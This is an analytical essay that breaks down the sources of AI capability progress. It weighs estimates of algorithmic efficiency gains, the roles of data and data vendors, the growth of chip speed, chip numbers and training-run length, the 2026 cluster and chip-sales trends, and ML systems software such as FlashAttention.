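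Suppose a test score rises 10 points with every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A skilled lab's methods are four times as efficient as an ordinary lab's, but it uses 1 unit of compute and the ordinary lab uses 16. Their effective compute is therefore 4 and 16, and the ordinary lab scores 10 points higher. An analyst who assumes their methods are equally efficient concludes that gaining 10 points takes 16 times as much compute. The next year, both labs use the same compute but make their methods four times as efficient, so each gains 10 points. The analyst estimates that efficiency rose 16-fold, when it rose fourfold.

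The error reverses if the skilled lab also has more compute. If it uses 4 units and the ordinary lab uses 1, their effective compute is 16 and 1, which puts them 20 points apart. The analyst concludes that a fourfold increase in compute produces all 20 points, so the same improvement the next year looks like a twofold gain.

Skill and resources could plausibly be correlated either positively or negatively. A company with a strong engineering team may also have the most resources, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to spend more. Whitfill simulated the resulting bias for dataset size, using the sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' data. When the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year, the estimate was 93 percent if the correlation between skill and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5 percent if it was +0.5.

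Whitfill also found a hint that the published estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, loss falls much faster as datasets grow (with an exponent of about 0.37) than it does in Ho and colleagues' equation (about 0.04). Taken at face value, this means they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and the compute required halves about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The 809-model study reduces the problem by estimating a separate effect for each developer, but the surest remedy is an experiment where researchers set the methods and compute themselves.

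### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component of a system, or replace it with an older version, and measure how much worse the system gets. They tested a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all language models now use some version of it.

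Most of the improvements were small. Moving the step that keeps signals in the network at a stable size reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44. Different schedules for slowing learning changed the result by less than 5 percent.

The combined gain was also smaller than the individual gains would predict. Multiplying them, including the step from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network to the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Removing one component from a modern system may do similar damage, which exaggerates how much that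 component contributed. Combining the gains claimed in separate papers would therefore overstate progress.

Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, such as better datasets, the researchers could explain only about a 76-fold gain in small models. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the gap between them grew. They estimated that no model can reduce the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, and subtracted this amount from each measured loss. The remaining loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19 percent of it for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM.

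Because of that small difference in slope, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. Based on the fitted curves, the advantage is about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, which are beyond the range of the experiments, and it roughly doubles with each further tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The improvements made to Transformers after 2017 hardly changed the slope.

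The researchers identified one other gain that depends on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should instead increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from published formulas, without testing it. They estimated almost no efficiency gain at 3 × 10^18 FLOP but a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they use for 2023.

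| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Tenfold steps | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's recommendation | 352-fold | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recommendation to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 3.53 | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At a small developer's level of compute, nearly all of that share would shrink or disappear.

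### Who gets the credit when a gain grows with compute

When gains depend on scale, log shares depend on the order in which the changes come, and Gundlach and colleagues' figures can be used to calculate how much the order matters. They assume that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 4,750-fold from 2017 to 2023. Over the same period, the advantage of the new methods over the LSTM grew from 77-fold to about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7). If all progress is measured by the compute an LSTM would have needed to match it, the total is about 6.2 million-fold, which can be divided in two ways.

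| Order of the changes | Credited to methods | Credited to compute | Log share of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods first, then more compute | 77-fold | 80,000-fold | 28% |
| More compute first, then methods | 1,300-fold | 4,750-fold | 46% |

The 17-fold difference between 77 and 1,300 is disputed. The inventors couldn't have achieved it on 2017 budgets, and extra chips alone wouldn't have produced it from LSTMs. The experiments can show that both the inventions and the extra chips were necessary, but not how to divide the credit between them. Even the gains that clearly came from methods weren't exclusive to today's leading developers, because Google and DeepMind published the two inventions and every other developer could use them for free.

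The measured speed of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of Transformers that share the same mixture-of-experts design and differ only in their growing compute. Their efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas could therefore be the growing advantage of one old idea, the Transformer, as compute increases.

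If compute grew only twofold a year instead of 4.1-fold, the apparent 63 percent would fall to about 27 percent, even if researchers were just as inventive. A forecast that assumes slower growth in chips but keeps algorithmic progress at its past rate would therefore be too optimistic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is one forecast that multiplies separate yearly rates for hardware (1.5-fold), spending (2.5-fold) and algorithms (threefold). It rounds the product down to tenfold.

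Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will not work without limits on compute. One likely reason is that methods already in use would keep becoming more valuable as developers bought more chips.

### How reliable the experiments are

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope therefore change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent either way, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their central estimate also differs between versions, at 6,930-fold in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference and 3,360-fold in the revised paper. The two scale-dependent changes account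 for a steadier share of the gain, close to 90 percent in the abstract and more than half in all of these checks.

The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and read only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts, in which case the experiments understate it. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Even the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is that of a typical notable model, and GPT-4, released that year, used roughly 1,600 times as much.

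The reconstruction also explains less of the earlier estimate than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues report a remaining gap of 6.5-fold, but this compares their 3,360-fold gain since 2012 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain since 2014. If the compute needed had halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be about 54,000-fold, which leaves a gap of 16-fold. Better data may explain part of this gap, since the experiments held the dataset fixed. The experiments also left out post-training and everything after 2023.

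Other research gives good reason to believe that some of the most important gains depend on scale, but it doesn't support the particular numbers, and the figure of 88 percent is much less certain. Earlier work on speech recognition found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as compute grew, though several studies of other architectures and optimisers found little difference in the rate of improvement. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports newer changes whose advantage over a standard Transformer increases with scale, but notes that constant gains are more common. It also cites work predicting a growing advantage for mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as a constant twofold gain.

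### Estimates since 2024

More recent estimates of the yearly gain tend to be higher than Ho and colleagues' original figure of about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one scale of capability. With training compute held constant, better methods add 0.297 units a year on that scale. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units, so a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The figure is about ninefold among the models with the most efficient methods, with estimates from threefold to 40-fold.

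In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. His guess is higher than the 2024 study's partly because he includes post-training, which that study left out. He considers the evidence poor. Analysts often have only a handful of models at each level of performance, and comparing a single pair can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, which would imply progress of 5^12-fold a year.

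Ho gives more weight to the agreement among different approaches, which all find gains of several times a year. In one easily checked case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a widely used test of knowledge after training with the same amount of compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two to six times a year, and reports that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

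The table uses that fivefold growth to turn each estimate into a log share for compute. The estimates cover different years and kinds of training, so the comparison is approximate.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Log share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI's review, best guess | 10-fold | 41% |
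| Epoch AI's review, 80% interval | 2-fold to 50-fold | 70% to 29% |

On this evidence, nobody can say with confidence whether compute or efficiency contributed more. It is even less certain how much methods contribute without more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates out the part of Gundlach and colleagues' earlier 6,930-fold total efficiency gain that doesn't depend on scale, and puts it at 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. By contrast, Ho and colleagues' halving time for much the same period implies that efficiency grew about 2.7-fold every year.

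### Better data and the firms that sell it

The high estimates are hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the later model nearly a million times as efficient. Ho points out in his review for Epoch AI that their designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks better data explains much of the gain, an argument he takes from the researcher Beren Millidge. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) acknowledges that changes to architecture and training methods have recently begun to matter more.

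Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a direct test in which Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while updating the recipe improved it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains.

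Patel and Han concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But they found that both changes together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. As in the ablations, the separate gains overstate the combined one, so the two-thirds share is only a rough guide.

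It may also be too high for frontier models. Small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to spare for poor text. For large models, filtering too strictly means repeating the same text many times, which can be worse than using more text of lower quality. The Dwarkesh Podcast post adds that many improvements in model design were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure.

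Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and takes $73 of computing to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold reduction consists of 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware. On a log scale, data would then account for 33 percent of the reduction and hardware for 28 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that much of a small developer's progress can come from other people's work. For example, nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages that Hugging Face gives away.

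Frontier developers also pay for data. Vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people, including specialists, to write examples and judge models' answers. Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models by scoring their attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including these environments.

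Nobody knows how much of the measured efficiency gain comes from purchased data. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment used only public text, so it didn't test purchased expert data or synthetic data, which other models generate. Patel and Han suggest comparing developers' spending on data with their spending on compute and researchers, to see how much value developers expect from data. That would help, but data's share of spending could understate its contribution, because a small dataset in a field where a model is weak could be worth far more than its price. Developers also add to the value of the data they buy by choosing which skills to pay for and how to use the data.

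Synthetic data and distillation make the credit even harder to divide, because the smaller model's training compute leaves out what was spent earlier on the larger model it learned from, as with Nvidia's Minitron. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Such savings help explain models that take little compute to train better than they explain new records, because imitating a larger model doesn't by itself produce a better one.

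Purchased data is a better candidate for explaining progress at the frontier itself. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Efficiency gains that appear only with more compute cannot easily explain that, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. If he is right, data vendors may account for a larger share of recent progress than of progress over the whole decade, when much of the improvement in data came from filtering web pages that anyone could download.

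## Why training compute grew: better chips, more chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using faster chips, using more of them or running them for longer. Measured on a log scale, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute used for the largest training runs since 2018, more chips for about 40 percent and longer runs for about a third. Chip makers therefore deserve only part of the credit for the AI progress that came from more compute, although they also helped to supply the additional chips.

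### Three growth rates

Epoch AI fitted separate trends for models that ranked in the top ten for training compute, and found that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Over six years, these rates would make chips 8 times as fast, multiply their number by 23 and lengthen a one-week run to three months. Together, they would increase training compute about 2,300-fold.

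The natural logarithms of the three rates are 0.344 for chip speed, 0.525 for number of chips and 0.425 for training time, which add up to 1.294. Chip speed's log share is therefore 0.344 / 1.294, or 27 percent. To estimate the uncertainty in the rates, Epoch repeated its fits on 500 random resamples of the models. In the last column of the table, one rate at a time varies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those fits while the other two stay at their medians.

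| Factor | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share | Share across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% | 24% to 29% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% | 35% to 46% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% | 27% to 38% |

The three rates multiply to 3.65-fold a year, less than the 4.17-fold Epoch found when it measured training compute directly. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, because developers often publish one of the three figures without the others, so each trend covers a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, and the difference from the direct measurement was not statistically significant.

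A fourth factor could be utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models that had utilisation estimates, which would account for 7 percent of the growth in training compute. Epoch left it out because the sample was small and the trend was slight.

The shares change fairly little when the analysis is done differently. When Epoch used only the top five models, the share for the number of chips rose from 40 to 48 percent. When it measured growth from 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year, which would raise the share for chip speed to about a third if the other rates stayed the same.

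*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined about 500 clusters of AI chips that opened between 2019 and early 2025. It found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year. Half of that growth came from more chips and half from faster ones, at 1.6-fold a year each. The paper also cites growth of 1.4-fold a year in the length of the largest training runs. At these rates, faster chips account for 37 percent of the growth in training compute, more chips for 37 percent and longer runs for 26 percent.

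Faster chips probably account for a larger share in this comparison because new clusters tend to contain the newest chips, while developers may train models on older ones. The data also cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A fair range for faster chips' share of the growth is therefore about a quarter to somewhat over a third.

### What developers decide and what they pay for

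The developer deserves most of the credit for this third of the growth because it decides how long a run lasts. A longer run does mean paying for the chips for longer, and nobody else can use them in the meantime.

The growth in the number of chips is harder to attribute to either developers or suppliers. Public estimates that Pilz and colleagues cite suggest that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100 chips in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. That increase required both factories able to make the chips and orders from developers and cloud companies, so no measurement will show which side was responsible for it.

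We can also split the growth into higher spending and more performance per dollar. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation. Since performance grew 2.5-fold a year, each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 70 percent of the growth in cluster performance, and performance per dollar for 30 percent. If we include longer runs, spending accounts for 51 percent of the growth in training compute, run length for 27 percent and performance per dollar for 22 percent. Epoch AI also attributed most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

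Gains in compute per dollar explain less of the growth in training compute than gains in chip speed, because faster chips cost more. Total hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so the cost per chip rose by almost 20 percent a year.

Some of that money was the supplier's profit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so Nvidia's products cost it about a quarter of what customers paid. Compute per dollar therefore measures only the technical improvement that suppliers passed on to their customers. If Nvidia doubled both a chip's speed and its price, compute per dollar would stay the same and Nvidia's engineers would get no credit for the faster chip.

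### Inside the chip

Developers train most AI models on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The company's K20X, from 2012, could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second, and its H100, about ten years later, could perform 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, divided this 1,000-fold gain into four factors.

The largest gain, 16-fold, came from simpler number formats. A chip can store a number in 32 binary digits (bits), or less precisely in 16 or 8. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit whole numbers takes up about 1/27 of the area and uses about 1/18 of the energy of one that multiplies 32-bit numbers with a decimal point. A chip of the same size can therefore do many more of the simpler multiplications.

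Complex instructions gave another 12.5-fold gain. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction, however much work the instruction does. A simple instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third uses 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so the overhead is 20 times as large. Nvidia added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The most efficient one Dally lists uses 160 picojoules for the arithmetic, so the overhead is less than a fifth of that.

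Smaller transistors, made with newer manufacturing processes, contributed only a 2.5-fold gain. The remaining twofold gain came from sparsity, which lets the chip skip calculations when some of a model's parameters are zero.

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which can perform 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. He called this a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, although his rounded factors multiply to 4,800.

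| Source of the gain | To the H100 | Log share | To the B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16-fold | 40% | 32-fold | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 37% | 12.5-fold | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5-fold | 13% | 3-fold | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 10% | 2-fold | 8% |
| Die size | none | 0% | 2-fold | 8% |

The new factor, die size, could count as either better chips or more chips. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each as large as the machinery can make, joined to work as one GPU. Counting each piece as a chip would move that twofold gain from "better" to "more". The B200 also draws more power. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so the extra power accounts for a factor of about four in the 5,000-fold gain.

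Dally's figures are for inference, the use of a finished model, and they overstate the gain for training. A 1,000-fold gain in ten years is a doubling every year, much faster than Epoch's 1.41-fold a year. Most of the difference probably comes from number formats and sparsity. An H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations a second only with 8-bit numbers and sparsity, compared with about 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers and no sparsity. Without the gains from formats and sparsity, Dally's 1,000-fold becomes 31-fold, the same as Epoch's rate over ten years. The match is partly luck, because the periods differ and developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training during Epoch's period.

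Nvidia also has an interest in how the credit is divided. In Dally's breakdown, more than three quarters of the 1,000-fold gain comes from formats and instructions, which Nvidia's designers control, and 13 percent from the manufacturing process, which comes from TSMC and its suppliers. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, makes the same contrast and credits Dally's research team with helping to deliver the gain. The design gains are real, but they depended partly on manufacturing, because smaller transistors made room for the extra circuits. The share credited to each would probably change depending on which we counted first.

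The breakdown gives the companies that make memory no share of the 1,000-fold gain, because Dally counted the operations a chip could perform if data always arrived in time. On many tasks, an H100 needs memory that delivers 3.4 trillion bytes a second to come near that speed.

Model developers also contributed to the 1,000-fold gain, because Nvidia's circuits for low-precision numbers and sparsity help only if a model can use them. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Dally's slides show that rounding to the nearest whole number can introduce an error of up to 33 percent. Developers have to find out which calculations can tolerate such errors, rescale the numbers to fit the format and sometimes retrain the model. Sparsity helps only if someone first sets enough of the parameters to zero without making the model worse. Lower precision and sparsity together account for half of the gain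 on a log scale.

### Combining the estimates

Combining Epoch's shares with the 809-model study by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough division of the improvement in frontier models. In the study's comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, the positive contributions to the rise in log-odds total 3.9, and compute accounts for 2.9 of that, or 74 percent. The table divides that 74 percent according to Epoch's three log shares.

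| Source of the gain | Share of positive contributions |
|---|---|
| Faster chips | 20% |
| More chips | 30% |
| Longer runs | 24% |
| Shared methods | 18% |
| The developer's own methods | 8% |

On these figures, suppliers' share is about 20 percent if they get credit only for faster chips, and about 50 percent if they also get all the credit for the number of chips. The lower figure is right if money was the only limit on how many chips a developer could use, and the higher one is right if chip production was. The true share was somewhere in between and probably changed from year to year.

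The table is only an illustration. Epoch's rates describe the largest models since 2018, while the study covers models of all sizes from October 2022 to March 2025. The calculation also leaves out the study's model effect of −1.3, which may reflect an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. If OpenAI used a tenth of the compute the study assumes, the share due to faster chips falls from 20 to 18 percent. Using Pilz and colleagues' data, which give chip speed a higher share, would raise it to 27 percent.

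A bigger problem is that the growth in compute between these two models was unusual. Meta trained Llama 2 on Nvidia's A100 chips, and OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4.5 on H100s, which are about 3.2 times as fast by Dally's figures. The study estimates that compute grew about 5,000-fold. On a log scale, a 3.2-fold gain is only 14 percent of that growth, so faster chips would account for about 10 percent of the improvement. Most of the extra compute must have come from more chips and longer runs. The 20 percent figure is better read as a typical rate over several years than as an explanation of the difference between these two models.

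By Dally's breakdown, the manufacturing process would account for 13 percent of the 20 percent, or less than 3 percent of the total. That figure covers only *improvements* in the process, and the effect of losing access to TSMC's factories would be far larger.

### How developers' demand led to better chips

The three growth rates also influenced each other. Dally told the 2023 conference that the rapid growth of language models had been "setting the pace for us in the hardware industry", because chip makers felt they had to meet the demand. Pilz and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle in which investment paid for better infrastructure, which led to more capable models, which attracted users and more investment. Developers may therefore deserve some of the credit for faster chips, since their spending gave suppliers a reason to design them.

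This can explain only part of the gain. By Dally's figures, chip performance rose 32-fold between Nvidia's K20X and its 2017 V100. On a log scale, that is half of the 1,000-fold gain, and it came before language models were a significant business. The V100 already had special instructions for neural networks, so Nvidia was designing with AI customers in mind, but those customers were spending far less than they do now. In 2019, companies owned only about 40 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' data, compared with about 80 percent in 2025. The largest of the early systems were government machines for scientific research.

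Demand from AI companies is now large enough to shape suppliers' plans years ahead. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By late October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and production capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that long-term contracts for memory explain most of the increase. A supplier that signs such contracts is relying on chip orders that customers may not yet have placed.

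Companies other than the leading developers also contribute to that demand. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Large cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in its latest quarter. They rent some of these chips to AI developers and use others for their own products and other customers. Google and Meta both develop AI and buy chips on this scale, so the developers' share of demand can't be counted exactly.

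This feedback is another reason log shares probably understate what would happen if one input stopped growing. If developers had held their budgets flat after 2018, they would have bought fewer chips, and Nvidia would have had less reason to improve them. If chips had instead stayed at their 2018 speed, models would have improved less, and investors would have had less reason to pay for larger clusters.

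### Clusters and chip sales in 2026

The largest clusters have recently grown faster than their earlier trend. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. The record rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, at xAI's Colossus 1, to 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated their own trend to about 500,000 by June 2026. By November, the largest site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

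Growth across the whole industry is slower. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July but made nearly $20 billion from them in the following quarter, which makes a temporary lull more plausible.

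Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue in that quarter was 110 percent higher than a year earlier. If its sales are representative of the market, spending on chips is growing about 2.1-fold a year. Computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so spending accounts for roughly 80 percent of that growth on a log scale. The estimate is crude because the capacity figure includes other companies' chips and covers a longer period, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that higher spending matters more than getting more computing per dollar.

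The computing power of Google's chip shipments grew through a similar mix of more chips and faster ones. Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). That was 65 percent more than in the second quarter, while the computing power of the shipments doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. On a log scale, the increase in chip numbers accounts for 72 percent of the doubling, and the switch to more powerful chips accounts for the rest. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had earlier put the world's stock of AI compute at just over 15 million H100-equivalents.

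Larger clusters do not necessarily mean larger training runs. In the first half of 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and released in July 2025. At 40 percent of maximum speed, a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in about 19 days. Developers may have trained much larger models without disclosing the compute, or they may have used the new capacity for experiments and for serving customers. Public information no longer shows how much of their compute developers use for training, so trends in clusters and chip sales indicate only how much they could use.

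### The limit on longer runs

Training time can't keep growing as it has. A run that must finish by a certain date can last longer only if it starts earlier, with older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later.

At the rates Epoch uses, better methods make compute three times as effective each year, and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. A run that starts a year earlier therefore uses chips and methods that are together 4.05 times less effective. The effective compute from a run of T years is proportional to T / 4.05^T, which is greatest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months).

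Epoch estimates that the limit on training time is between 6.1 and 14.2 months. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast methods are improving. Anson Ho's review for Epoch gives a best guess of tenfold a year, and at that rate the same formula puts the limit at only 4.6 months. Epoch found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that it would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Some developers may therefore have reached it already.

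If run length stops growing and the other two rates stay the same, training compute will grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.65-fold. To make up the difference with more chips alone, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold. They could do this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5.

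The largest sites have recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which would be nearly enough to keep training compute growing at the old rate even if runs got no longer. But the supply of new chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest developers can keep up that pace only by taking a growing share of them.

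## The software between chip and model

Developers can also get more computing out of the chips they already have. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other chips, and better software shortens the wait. The fraction of their rated speed that chips achieve is called utilisation, and its rise accounts for only about 7 percent of the growth in training compute. That figure greatly understates the importance of software, because each new generation of chips would run far below its rated speed without new code.

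### From Python to the chip

Researchers usually write a model in the programming language Python, using a framework such as Meta's PyTorch, the best known, or Google's JAX. The framework breaks the model into operations such as matrix multiplication, and for each operation the chip runs a small program called a kernel. Programmers can write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA or take ready-made ones from Nvidia's libraries, such as cuDNN. AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm.

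A compiler translates code into instructions for a particular chip and can merge several operations into one kernel. The compiler tools that *CAKE* (2026) cites come from different groups. In 2019, Philippe Tillet and two colleagues presented Triton, a language and compiler for kernels, which Tillet later developed further at OpenAI. Google researchers described MLIR, a shared foundation for building compilers. The PyTorch team released Helion, a kernel language, in 2025.

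Other software, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, splits a large model across thousands of chips. Different chips can hold different layers of the model or parts of the same layer, and groups of chips can work on different text and then combine their updates. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a badly planned split leaves many of them idle.

Once a model is finished, serving software runs it for users. It groups requests so that the chip can read the model's parameters from memory once and use them for many answers. Nvidia makes one such program, TensorRT-LLM, and another, vLLM, began at the University of California, Berkeley. Chip suppliers, AI developers and universities have all contributed to this software, and much of it is free.

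### Why attention was slow

FlashAttention is a good example of how much one piece of this software can matter. It is a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. Dao, Fu and colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo introduced it in *FlashAttention* (2022).

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a million scores. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the information held for each token.

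The standard method spent much of its time moving these numbers in and out of memory. Nvidia's A100 chip has 40 to 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which can deliver 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, and about 20 megabytes of memory on the processor itself, which can deliver around 19 terabytes a second. The full table of scores was too big for the faster memory, so the chip wrote the scores to the slower memory, read them back to apply softmax, wrote out the weights and read those back too.

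Dao and colleagues avoided this by working through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory. Softmax divides by a total over all of a token's scores, which isn't known until the last block, so they kept running totals. Suppose four tokens have unnormalised weights of 2, 6, 1 and 3 and hold the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first two weights add up to 8, and multiplying each by its value and adding the results gives 140. The last two weights add up to 4 and give 150. The answer is (140 + 150) / (8 + 4), or about 24.2, the same as if the chip had handled all four together. The real program also rescales the running totals when it meets a larger score, to stop the numbers from growing too big.

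Training uses the attention weights again when the chip calculates how to adjust the model. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, which takes more arithmetic but moves less data. The table shows the effect on an A100 running the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2 model.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
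| Data moved to and from high-bandwidth memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

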